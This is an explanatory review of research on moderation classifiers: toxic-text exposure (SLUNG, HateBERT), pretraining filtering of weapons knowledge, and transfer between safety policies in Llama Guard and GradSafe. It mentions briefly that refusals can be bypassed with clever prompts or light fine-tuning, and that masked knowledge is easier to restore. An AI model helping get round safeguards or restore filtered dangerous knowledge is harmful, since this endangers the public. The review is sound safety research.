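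Take an invented forum thread: "You people are vermin. Mods, please ban this account." A toxicity classifier first scores each sentence, and every token in a high-scoring sentence gets the label l = 1. The other tokens get l = 0. The model then processes the whole thread, and the total penalty is

L = −Σ [ 1(l_i = 1) · f(x_i) + 1(l_i = 0) · log p(x_i) ]

The sum runs over all tokens. The term 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and p(x_i) is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given everything before it. Tokens in the harmless sentence therefore incur the usual penalty, −log p. For tokens in the abusive sentence, the penalty depends on the choice of f:

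- In Masked SLUNG, f = 0. The model gets no reward for predicting "vermin" and no penalty for failing to.
- In Unlikelihood SLUNG, f = log(1 − p). If the model gives "vermin" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.02 it is only 0.02. Training pushes the probability down.

In both cases the abusive sentence stays in the context for the harmless one. A model can predict the word "ban" more easily if it has detected the abuse before it. Training on "ban" therefore also changes how the model represents "vermin", even when "vermin" itself carries no penalty.

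Wang and colleagues started from a nearly finished Olmo model with 1 billion parameters, whose corpus had already gone through strict toxicity filtering. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training with about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents mixed in, roughly 5% of the total. Even toxic documents contain harmless sentences, so the team divided the tokens by their sentence's toxicity score and compared five treatments:

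| Treatment | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk baseline | Predicted | Absent | Absent |
| Toxic baseline | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Masked SLUNG | Predicted | Context only | Context only |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Predicted | Predicted | Pushed down |

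They ran the training three times for each treatment except the original model, with different Reddit documents each time. They then fitted linear probes to the last layer using 8,000 labelled comments from CivilComments, a collection of reader comments on news sites, and measured AUROC on another 2,000. Half the comments in each set were toxic.

The original model performed worst. Adding only the non-toxic Reddit sentences did not help the probes, which is evidence against the idea that any forum text would help. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text did help, and both forms of SLUNG helped more.

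The most informative comparison is between the low-risk baseline and Masked SLUNG. Both learned to predict the same kind of Reddit text, the 97 million non-toxic tokens, but Masked SLUNG also saw the surrounding toxic sentences as context, and only Masked SLUNG improved recognition. The model did not have to be trained to produce toxic sentences to get better at recognising them. The low-risk baseline contained less Reddit text overall, but another 115 million tokens of harmless chat seem unlikely to have changed the result, since the first 97 million did not improve recognition.

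In a smaller set of runs, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens out of 1 billion training tokens. Recognition kept improving as the amount grew, both for the toxic baseline and for Masked SLUNG, though each result came from a single run. They also trained the main models to follow instructions, using 150,000 general examples. This raised every model's probe scores, and the SLUNG models stayed ahead, so their advantage lasted through at least one later stage of training.

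The unlikelihood version also made the model worse than the masked version at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 17.9 against 17.1. Penalising abusive sentences seems to have pushed the model away from Reddit's style in general.

### From better representations to fewer labels

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Labels used to test recognition |
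|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic documents or whole sources removed | Model size, training steps, fine-tuning data | Full training sets |
| Li and colleagues | Share of 4chan text, 0–25% | Model size, amount of clean text | About 7,170 for probes, 4 in prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | Treatment of 212 million Reddit tokens | Starting model, length of training | 8,000 for probes |

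None of these studies includes a learning curve, so each gives a vertical gap but no label multiplier. The gap can't be safely converted into a multiplier, because the same gap is worth many more labels where a learning curve is flat than where it is steep. Two of the studies trained probes on thousands of labels, and the third fine-tuned models on full training sets. The gap may well be larger with 100 labels, as it often is in other fields, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

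Li and colleagues' paper does contain a two-by-two comparison of the kind needed to detect synergy, but it concerns the toxicity of a model's own output. The earlier stage is pretraining with 10% 4chan text. The later stage is steering, which finds the direction for toxicity with a labelled probe and pushes the model's activations away from it as it writes. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better:

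| Toxicity of output on Toxigen prompts | No steering | Weak steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining | 41.40 | 36.30 |
| 10% 4chan text | 49.50 | 16.25 |

The 4chan text made the output 8 points worse without steering but 20 points better with it. Toxicity with both was therefore 28 points lower than their separate effects would predict. The synergy also appears in percentage terms, since steering reduced toxicity by 12% in the clean model and 67% in the model trained on 4chan text. Steering depends on finding a good direction for toxicity, so this is indirect evidence that exposure improved the direction. It is not evidence that a classifier built on the 4chan model would need fewer labels.

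### Evidence from 2026

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest larger-scale follow-up in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Li and colleagues used. One model trained only on safe text. The others trained on a mixture, either from the start or after using only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of training. The mixture included material made from harmful web pages, such as rewrites that explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

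Linear probes separated safe from harmful web text better when the models switched to this material earlier. That agrees with the smaller experiments, but the improvement was slight unless the team also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. Classifiers decided where the tag went, so the tagged models trained on safety judgements as well as harmful text, which makes their results harder to interpret. Models that switched earlier also trained on more of the new material, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. It doesn't replicate the earlier studies, because the team didn't vary the share of raw toxic text or fine-tune a classifier on the results.

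In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the pretraining data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They then fitted linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The filtered models were only marginally worse at this than unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models grew. This result appears at first to contradict the findings above.

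Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a subject missing from a model's training is easy to recognise. Medical words are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so a probe only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. Toxicity is different because most of its words also occur in harmless text, and the model has to learn what they mean in combination. To check this, they tested whether probes could separate neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The filtered models, which had trained on neither subject, did struggle with this.

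Safety policies usually require the harder kind of distinction. A guard model has to distinguish a student's question about how a nerve agent affects the body from a request for help making one. If a filter has removed the whole subject from the pretraining data, the model may recognise that both are about nerve agents but still be unable to tell them apart. This is an inference from Rathi and Radford's experiments on medical text, which did not test a content policy.

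They also report a small result with plentiful labels. To build the filter itself, they pretrained small models and fitted probes with 8.2 million labelled tokens. Making biomedical papers half of the pretraining corpus did not clearly improve F1, which changed from 0.830 to 0.834 on one test set and from 0.880 to 0.877 on another. The original corpus was educational web text that already included some medicine, so this compared some exposure with a lot. Still, the result fits the usual pattern in which related pretraining adds little once there are enough labels.

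### Why developers filter anyway

Even if exposure to harmful text helps a model recognise it, developers can have reason to filter it out, because most are building a model that writes and need more from it than recognition. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest filter on C4 cut their measure of toxic output by 52%, while the inverse filter raised it by 16%. A milder filter reduced recognition by less than 1%, but it also cut toxic output much less than the strictest filter did.

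The argument for removing harmful text is stronger when the text is about weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of an experimental corpus, because knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Methods for making a model forget often leave the knowledge recoverable or damage other abilities. Filtering also reduces what people can extract if they get around a model's trained refusals, which Rathi and Radford note is possible with clever prompts or a little fine-tuning.

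Chen and colleagues compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered corpora of equal size. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous science from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over the 25% expected from guessing. It caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. They didn't test whether the filtered model could still recognise a dangerous request, an ability that the toxicity experiments suggest might suffer.

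Filtering can also make a chatbot less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning on mathematics. The rate was 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw web text and 43.8% for one pretrained only on the safest part of it. Adding rewritten versions of the harmful text, with context explaining the risks, lowered the rate to 33.6%. They attribute the higher rate for safe-only text to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. This explanation is plausible, but compliance depends on much more than whether a model recognises harmful text.

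As a different compromise, SLUNG keeps the harmful text in training but doesn't reward the model for reproducing it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained with Masked SLUNG recognised toxic text better than models trained ordinarily on the same text, and produced much less toxic output. The method suits toxicity because the harm is in the words themselves, so a model that understands insults but doesn't write them is safe in that respect.

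With weapons, the danger comes from what the model understands. In their second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about fictitious authors while masking the authors' names. The model wrote a name in only 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training, but it still answered 21% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 28%. This would be a good result if the training text were copyrighted, but a bad one if it explained how to make a pathogen.

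Rathi and Radford tested nearly the same masking technique to remove knowledge, and a stricter version that hid the medical tokens from the model completely. Restoring the lost ability by fine-tuning took roughly four times as much medical text after hiding as after masking. Letting a model see dangerous text as context therefore makes the knowledge easier to restore.

A company can avoid much of this conflict by pretraining its guard model on a different corpus from the chatbot's. It can keep the guard model's weights private, and users never see any text the model might write. Even a filtered model may be a reasonable starting point. *DETER* (2026), a study of how to make filtered knowledge harder to restore, found that the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of biomedical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting text is not the same as classifying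 it, but a developer may be able to supply the missing exposure with a small amount of text, after general pretraining and without any labels. HateBERT, a small model with extra pretraining on abusive Reddit posts, is an early attempt to do this for hate speech.

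## Does further pretraining on abusive posts help a small moderation model?

Further pretraining on abusive posts probably helps a small moderation model a little, but ordinary social-media text seems to help about as much. In its developers' tests, HateBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on abusive posts, beat plain BERT by 0.6 to 3.8 points of F1 after both were fine-tuned on 10,000 or more labels. That lead shrinks or disappears in most later comparisons. There seem to be no published learning curves with and without this stage on an abuse task, so we don't know how many labels it saves.

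### Two kinds of extra text

BERT is an encoder with 110 million parameters that Google released in 2018. Google trained it on books and English Wikipedia, which contain little writing like that in comment threads. To adapt it, a developer collects posts, hides some of the words (typically 15%) and trains the model to predict them. The developer then swaps the word-prediction head for a classification head and fine-tunes the model as usual.

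*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two sources of text for further pretraining. Domain-adaptive pretraining uses a large corpus of the same general kind as the task's text, which for a moderation team might be millions of posts from assorted forums. Task-adaptive pretraining uses the unlabelled text of the task itself, such as the posts already waiting for the team's annotators.

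They tried both on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor to BERT, using eight classification tasks from biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews, none of which involved abuse. Domain-adaptive pretraining improved seven of the eight scores. Pretraining further on text from an unrelated field lowered five of them, so longer training alone does not explain the benefit.

For one task, which was to identify the role of each sentence in the summary of a medical trial, they fine-tuned with 500 labels as well as with the full set. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

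| Continued pretraining on | 500 labels | About 180,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| Biomedical papers (47 GB) | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| All the task's own texts, without labels (27 MB) | 83.4 | 87.7 |
| The papers, then the task's texts | 83.8 | 87.8 |

Further pretraining on biomedical papers raised the score by 3.2 points with 500 labels and by 0.4 with the full set. It removed 15% of the remaining error with 500 labels but only 3% with the full set, so a ceiling effect does not fully explain the smaller gain. If the score rose by the same amount with every doubling of labels, gaining 3.2 points from labels alone would take about 11 times as many. Learning curves are usually steeper at the start, so the multiplier at 500 labels is probably smaller.

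Extra pretraining on the task's own texts worked slightly better than extra pretraining on a corpus well over a thousand times larger, but only when there were plenty of task texts. When Gururangan and colleagues used just the 500 labelled texts, the score rose by only 0.5.

### HateBERT

Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) used domain-adaptive pretraining to build HateBERT. They gathered about 1.5 million comments, or 43 million tokens, from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They then trained BERT on this text for 100 passes, which took 18 days on one graphics processor. Only 17% of the comments contained a word from their list of strongly offensive terms, so much of the corpus was ordinary conversation within those communities.

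Further pretraining changed which words the model predicts. For the prompt "Women are", BERT ranked "excluded" and "encouraged" highest, while HateBERT's top three words were all insults.

Caselli and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on three collections of tweets. OffensEval counts any profanity or insult as a violation. AbusEval consists of the same tweets with new labels, which count only language that attacks a person or group. HatEval covers hatred of women and migrants. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for allowed posts, over five fine-tuning runs:

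| Dataset | Training tweets | BERT | HateBERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 13,240 | 80.3 ± 0.6 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 0.6 |
| AbusEval | 13,240 | 72.7 ± 0.8 | 76.5 ± 0.6 | 3.8 |
| HatEval | 10,000 | 48.0 ± 0.8 | 51.6 ± 0.7 | 3.6 |

The first two rows use the same tweets and the same number of labels, and differ only in how they define a violation. HateBERT's gain was negligible where swearing alone counted as a violation, but substantial on AbusEval, where the model had to tell swearing from an attack. It may have learned that distinction from the banned communities' posts. But AbusEval also has fewer violations, 2,749 against 4,400, so the larger gain could equally come from a shortage of positive examples.

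The HatEval gain is harder to interpret. HateBERT scored only 64.5 on violations alone, and a program that flagged every tweet in the test set would score 58.9. Part of the trouble is the dataset, because tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labeled hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026, *Self-Train, Then Buy*).

Caselli and colleagues also tested each fine-tuned model on the other datasets:

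| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | AbusEval | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| OffensEval | HatEval | 54.5 | 54.7 |
| AbusEval | OffensEval | 71.0 | 71.3 |
| AbusEval | HatEval | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| HatEval | OffensEval | 57.2 | 54.3 |
| HatEval | AbusEval | 59.0 | 55.5 |

They conclude that HateBERT carries over to new datasets better than BERT, especially from datasets with broad definitions of abuse to those with narrow ones. The table supports this only weakly. The largest gain is between OffensEval and AbusEval, which use the same tweets, and two of the other gains are 0.3 points or less. After fine-tuning on HatEval, HateBERT was about 3 points worse than BERT on both of the other datasets. Both models also did much better on HatEval after training on AbusEval than after training on HatEval itself, which again suggests that HatEval's training labels are a poor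 guide to its test set.

### Does the text have to be abusive?

Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), two of whom were among HateBERT's four developers, tested this directly in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*. They collected 1.5 million English texts from forum threads, comment pages and similar sites, without selecting for hate, and continued BERT's pretraining on them. They then fine-tuned BERT, HateBERT and the new model on 72,791 labels from seven English datasets.

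The forum model had the highest English average at 86.9, followed by BERT at 86.6 and HateBERT at 86.1. A simple mean of the seven test scores separates them more clearly, at 79.0, 77.5 and 76.9. On AbusEval, HateBERT led BERT by only 0.1 points, down from 3.8 in the 2021 experiment, while the forum model led BERT by 3.7. The comparison with 2021 is inexact because the models here were trained on a mixture of datasets with different definitions of hate. The forum corpus also had nearly three times as many tokens as HateBERT's, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs. Still, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that abusive text matters most.

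Tweets lead to a similar conclusion. Masud, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Critical Learning Dynamics of PLMs for Hate Speech Detection*, compared BERT and HateBERT with BERTweet, an encoder that trained on 850 million tweets of all kinds. In one experiment they trained a single layer of each encoder plus a classification head, and kept the other layers fixed. These are the best macro F1 scores for each model:

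| Dataset | Training examples | BERT | HateBERT | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem | 6,077 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| OLID (the OffensEval tweets) | 9,930 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 81.7 |
| HateXplain | 11,303 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Davidson | 13,940 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Dynabench | 23,143 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| Founta | 33,293 | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Toxigen | 141,159 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 82.7 |

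Each figure is the best of many combinations of layer and random seed, so the small differences mean little. HateBERT gained most on Toxigen and on Dynabench, whose examples people wrote to fool a classifier. BERTweet, whose pretraining didn't focus on abuse, gained about twice as much on both. But it was also pretrained on far more text than HateBERT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of text.

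These results seem to conflict with the SLUNG experiments, where harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition but toxic ones did. The difference may be due to the starting models. SLUNG used Olmo, which had already been trained on a large amount of web text, whereas informal English was largely new to BERT. The first benefit of a Reddit corpus for BERT may therefore be exposure to informal English, whether or not the posts are abusive.

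Masud and colleagues found another hint of this in 84 checkpoints saved during RoBERTa's pretraining. With the encoder frozen, hate-speech detection peaked at around the second checkpoint and then fell rapidly. They suggest, but did not test, that a model that has not fully learned the syntax of well-written English may classify noisy posts better.

### Frozen encoders and Singlish

HateBERT does better when the encoder stays frozen and only a classification head is trained on the labels. With the largest head that Masud and colleagues tried, it beat BERT by 5 points on Davidson and by 3 to 4 on OLID, HateXplain and Dynabench. It also beat BERTweet on every dataset in their detailed scores, although they call BERTweet the better model in their discussion. Training even one encoder layer removed nearly all of HateBERT's lead over BERT on Davidson and OLID. Fine-tuning can apparently supply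 much of what continued pretraining would add, at least with thousands of labels.

When encoders are frozen, scores also depend heavily on chance. Masud and colleagues compared five copies of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed. With the same seed for the classification head, scores on OLID ranged from 64.7 to 73.1. The ± figures for HateBERT come from repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained model, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs.

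The most discouraging result for HateBERT comes from Singapore. Foo and Khoo (2024), in *LionGuard*, describe a moderation model for Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a simple classifier on its output. With tens of thousands of machine-labelled posts to train on, this tests the encoder's existing representation and not its value when labels are scarce. They also ran masked-word training on 500,000 posts from the same forums. The AUPRC for safe against unsafe posts was:

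| Encoder | Parameters | As released | After masked-word training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Large | 326 million | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| SingBERT | 110 million | 0.194 | 0.191 |
| BERT Base | 110 million | 0.178 | – |
| HateBERT | 110 million | 0.083 | 0.187 |

BGE Large is a general embedding model that represents a text's meaning as a single list of numbers. SingBERT is a BERT model adapted to Singlish and Manglish, its Malaysian counterpart. Between 6% and 8% of the posts were unsafe, so HateBERT's 0.083 is about what random guessing would score.

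Foo and Khoo call the effect of masked-word training negligible, and it was slightly harmful for BGE Large, the model they chose. But HateBERT's score more than doubled, to roughly the level of plain BERT. Training on local posts seems to have fixed HateBERT's representation of Singlish, which had been useless, without giving it any advantage from its earlier training on abuse.

The choice of starting model mattered far more than either kind of extra text. Foo and Khoo suspect that BGE Large led because of both its size and its embedding design. Neither explains the lead alone, since BERT Large has slightly more parameters but scored 0.183, and the much smaller BGE Small is also an embedding model but scored 0.171. The results show that an encoder specialised in American-style abuse can fail completely on another variety of English, but they don't contradict HateBERT's original scores, because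 Foo and Khoo never fine-tuned the encoders.

Continued pretraining can also help in this setting. Foo and Khoo cite a study by Haber and colleagues in which domain adaptation improved two multilingual encoders' detection of toxic Reddit comments in Singlish, Malay and Indonesian.

### Does it help more when labels are scarce?

The medical example suggests that it should, but the evidence on abuse is indirect. In the seven-dataset comparison above, the gains from HateBERT do not shrink as the training sets grow, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. The monolingual models that Dang and colleagues trained on web text also show no simple pattern with label count. They beat BERT by 0.5 points in Spanish with 17,675 labels, 3.1 in German with 27,948 and 0.3 in English with 72,791.

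Their multilingual model looks more encouraging. It beat BERT by 1.5 points after fine-tuning on seven datasets and by 0.6 after fine-tuning on all sixteen. They conclude that continued pretraining helps most when labels are limited. But the larger set also added Spanish and included training data for more of the test sets, so the extra labels are only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

Dang and colleagues also report results without English labels. After fine-tuning only on Spanish, HateBERT averaged 55.4 on English and BERT averaged 36.8. With 72,791 English labels, HateBERT was half a point behind BERT. These results would fit continued pretraining replacing labels, but much of the gap without English labels may come from the decision threshold. BERT scored 30.3 on HateXplain, where a program that flagged nothing would score about 29. BERT was therefore apparently flagging very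 little, and a few English labels might have corrected that.

Developers are now applying further pretraining to newer encoders, though mostly in other fields. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) describes further pretraining of ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, on 13 billion words of US court opinions, about 300 times the size of HateBERT's corpus. The closest recent work on social media that Dang and colleagues cite is AfroXLMR-Social (2025), which covers 19 African languages and improved F1 by 1% to 30%.

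A team with unlabelled posts can now also have a larger model label them. Shubeli and colleagues took BERT models already fine-tuned on one hate-speech dataset and adapted them to another, using up to 2,000 human labels from the new dataset. Without any of those labels, training on high-confidence labels from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the average AUROC from 0.672 to 0.861. In most of the six dataset pairings, training on 2,000 human labels alone did worse than the best method that used none.

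## Does training on one safety policy cut the labels needed for another?

Training on one safety policy probably cuts the labels needed for another, at least when both policies apply to similar text. In the main experiment, a model already trained on Meta's policy needed about a fifth as many labels for a second policy as the same model without that training. But training on Meta's policy used more than twice as many labels as it saved, and the comparison was somewhat unfair to the model without that training.

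### The Llama Guard experiment

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first model in Meta's Llama Guard series. The researchers took 13,997 prompts from an Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and had one of Meta's models answer them. Meta's red team, which normally tries to provoke models into misbehaving, labeled every prompt and every answer as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into six categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama2-7b, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of the prompt-answer pairs (about 10,500) and kept the rest for testing.

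Llama Guard receives the policy as part of its input, as a list of categories with definitions. To make the model use the list instead of memorising it, its developers sometimes removed the category that an example violated and changed the label to "safe". For instance, a question about buying an illegal gun becomes "safe" if the list no longer mentions weapons or crime. This may be why the training carries over to a new policy, which the model receives as another list.

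The second policy came from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna, and found 7.1% of them toxic under definitions borrowed from OffensEval. Half of the prompts form the training set.

Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard and plain Llama2-7b on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of that half and measured AUPRC. Llama Guard trained on 20% scored about as well as plain Llama2-7b trained on 100%. Llama Guard scored higher when both models had the same amount of data.

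That is a label multiplier of about 5, measured at the plain model's best score. The figure is rough because the team tested only four training sizes, and 20% of the training half contains only about 72 toxic prompts, so a different random draw could have shifted the result. The team varied the amount of ToxicChat data and whether the model went through the earlier stage, but not the size of that stage, so the experiment can't show whether 2,000 of Meta's labels would have worked as well as 10,500.

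Llama Guard can also adapt to a second policy without further training. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it had an AUPRC of 0.837 with Meta's categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category to the prompt, a few dozen in all, raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own moderation service, a dedicated classifier.

### The label accounts

ToxicChat's training half has 5,083 prompts, and a fifth of that is 1,017, so Llama Guard saved about 4,070 labels. The earlier stage used about 10,500. If every later policy brought the same saving, the total saved would exceed the number used in the earlier stage after the third policy.

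This count overstates the benefit of the earlier stage for two reasons. First, Meta's red team judged prompts and answers separately, so it made about 21,000 judgements. Second, Lin and colleagues explain in a post about ToxicChat that people labelled only 5,634 of its 10,166 prompts. For the rest, they accepted a very low Perspective API score as evidence that the prompt was harmless. The saving in human labels is therefore only about 2,250.

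| What counts as a label | Spent on the earlier stage | Saved on ToxicChat | Policies needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt–answer pair; all ToxicChat labels | 10,500 | 4,070 | 3 |
| One per prompt–answer pair; human ToxicChat labels only | 10,500 | 2,250 | 5 |
| Prompts and answers separately; all ToxicChat labels | 21,000 | 4,070 | 6 |
| Prompts and answers separately; human ToxicChat labels only | 21,000 | 2,250 | 10 |

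The saving looks even smaller relative to the labels Meta used if we count only violations. Nearly half of Meta's prompts, about 5,100, were unsafe. ToxicChat's whole training half has about 360 toxic prompts, and starting from Llama Guard saved labeling about 290 of them. But Meta's violations were much easier to find. An annotator has to read about 14 prompts to find a toxic one in ordinary chatbot traffic like ToxicChat's, but only about two to find an unsafe one in the Anthropic data Meta used.

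The savings on a second policy need to cover the cost of the first set of labels only if a company would collect that first set purely as preparation. Meta needed labels for its own policy anyway, so any saving on a second policy was an added benefit. Because Meta released Llama Guard's weights, other developers can start from the model without paying for the 10,500 pairs.

### Did Llama Guard just know how to answer?

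Before fine-tuning on ToxicChat, plain Llama2-7b produced malformed text instead of answering "safe" or "unsafe", so Inan and colleagues set its AUPRC to zero, compared with 0.626 for Llama Guard. Random guessing would have scored about 0.07. Part of Llama Guard's advantage may therefore be that it had already learned the answer format.

The format is unlikely to explain the whole saving. If the plain model needed 500 examples to learn to answer with one of two words, that would account for only 500 of the 4,000 labels that Llama Guard saved.

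Too little training might explain more. Llama Guard's first stage made 500 very small updates to the weights in roughly one pass through its data. If the ToxicChat runs used the same settings and a single pass, plain Llama2-7b made at most about 240 updates on the full training half, while Llama Guard with 20% of the data made about 550 across both stages. The plain model may therefore have needed more passes through the same data rather than more labels.

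A fairer control would be a model that already follows instructions. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested the chat version of Llama2-7b on ToxicChat without further training. The chat model had an F1 of 0.373, compared with 0.517 for Llama Guard and about 0.13 for a program that flags everything. It caught 82% of toxic prompts, but only 24% of its flags were correct. Llama Guard's advantage was therefore much smaller than a starting score of zero suggests. Xie and colleagues did not fine-tune the chat model as a classifier, so we don't know how quickly it would have caught up.

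There seems to be no published repeat of the full ToxicChat comparison with a newer model. The closest later experiment is by Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which follows instructions, and fine-tuned it on different amounts of WildGuardMix, the training data for WildGuard. Each example included a written explanation of its label by a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The average F1 on seven safety benchmarks was:

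| Training examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.774 |
| 500 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 0.842 |
| Full training set | 0.841 |

The first 500 examples brought four fifths of the total gain. An earlier stage could therefore save this model at most 500 examples in reaching an F1 of 0.828, and a stage that used 10,500 labels would have to help with at least 21 later policies to save as many labels as it used. This calculation is rough, because the explanations, at about 300 tokens each, probably taught the model more than bare labels would have. But it suggests that Llama Guard's saving of 4,000 labels depended on a weak starting point.

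Even an instruction-tuned model is an imperfect control, because its developers have usually trained it to refuse harmful requests. A better control would be Llama2-7b fine-tuned on as many labels as Llama Guard, in the same answer format, but for an unrelated task such as judging film reviews. Any advantage Llama Guard still had would then come from its safety labels.

With the full training half, a ceiling effect also ruled out synergy. Llama Guard led the plain model by 0.626 before fine-tuning, counting the plain model's score as zero. After fine-tuning, the plain model scored above 0.626, so even a perfect score would have put Llama Guard less than 0.374 ahead. The lead would still have shrunk if the untuned plain model were given 0.07 instead of zero, because the starting lead would have been 0.556.

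### Using a chatbot's refusal training instead

GradSafe, a method by Xie and colleagues, adapts to ToxicChat with few labels and no fine-tuning of the language model. It uses a chatbot's existing safety training. It pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the change to the model's weights that would make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts should produce similar gradients because each change has to undo the model's tendency to refuse.

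The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradients for two harmful prompts and two harmless ones, each followed by "Sure".
2. Divide the gradients into about 2.5 million slices (the rows and columns of the weight matrices) and average the two harmful gradients to get a reference for each slice.
3. Keep the slices in which the harmful gradients resemble the reference much more than the harmless ones do. This leaves about 200,000.
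4. For a new prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between its gradient and the reference in each of those slices.

GradSafe-Zero averages these similarities to get a score. GradSafe-Adapt instead trains a logistic regression on them, using ToxicChat labels.

GradSafe-Zero had an AUPRC of 0.755 on ToxicChat using only its four reference prompts. GradSafe-Adapt reached 0.816 with the full training half, and with 20% of that half it did about as well as Llama Guard fine-tuned on all of it. On this evidence, GradSafe-Adapt needed about 80% fewer labels than Llama Guard for similar performance, the same reduction Llama Guard had shown over plain Llama2-7b.

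The comparison is loose because Xie and colleagues copied the Llama Guard curve from the original paper instead of rerunning the experiment. Their own tests of existing systems don't quite match the earlier ones. They measured 0.635 for Llama Guard without adaptation and 0.487 for Perspective API, while Inan and colleagues reported 0.626 and 0.532.

GradSafe also depends on earlier human judgements about safety, which don't appear in its label count because they were used to train the chatbot it runs on. It worked on the chat version of Llama2-7b, which Meta had trained to behave safely, but not on the version with only general pretraining. On XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to catch models that refuse too readily, AUPRC was 0.936 with the chat version and 0.574 with the pretrained-only version. Random guessing would score about 0.44.

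### Which policies transfer?

Llama Guard and ToxicChat both cover prompts people write to chatbots. Policies for other kinds of text transfer less well. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on six older datasets and tested each model on ToxicChat without using any ToxicChat labels. ConvAbuse, a dataset of abuse aimed at conversational AI systems, gave the highest F1 of the six, 51.6. Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, gave 28.4, and film reviews gave 0. Training on all six together gave 42.7, less than ConvAbuse alone. Training on ToxicChat's own data gave 72.1. HateBERT, already fine-tuned to detect abuse, caught 77% of the toxic prompts, but only 6% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

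Some of the low scores may again come from a badly placed threshold, but the results show that training on more policies in the earlier stage doesn't always help.

The most detailed evidence on which tasks transfer comes from Microsoft. In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another general language model, on about 175,000 examples of 20 moderation tasks. Fifteen came from two public datasets, and five were Microsoft's private tasks. In one experiment they trained the model without the private data, then tested it on four of the private policies. The last column of the table, calculated from their F1 scores, shows how much of the total gain came from public labels.

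| Private policy | Plain Mistral-7B | Public labels only | Public and private labels | Share of gain from public labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.486 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 99% |
| Self-harm | 0.556 | 0.813 | 0.856 | 86% |
| Sexual content | 0.010 | 0.639 | 0.802 | 79% |
| Hate | 0.642 | 0.700 | 0.827 | 31% |

Each of these policies had about 3,700 private training labels. The violence labels added almost nothing to what the model had already learned from the public datasets, but the hate labels made a large difference, perhaps because organisations define hate speech so differently.

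The first column has the same weakness as the Llama Guard experiment. Wang and colleagues counted answers in the wrong format as errors, which may be why plain Mistral-7B scored 0.010 on sexual content. The difference between the second and third columns is more reliable because both models had learned the format.

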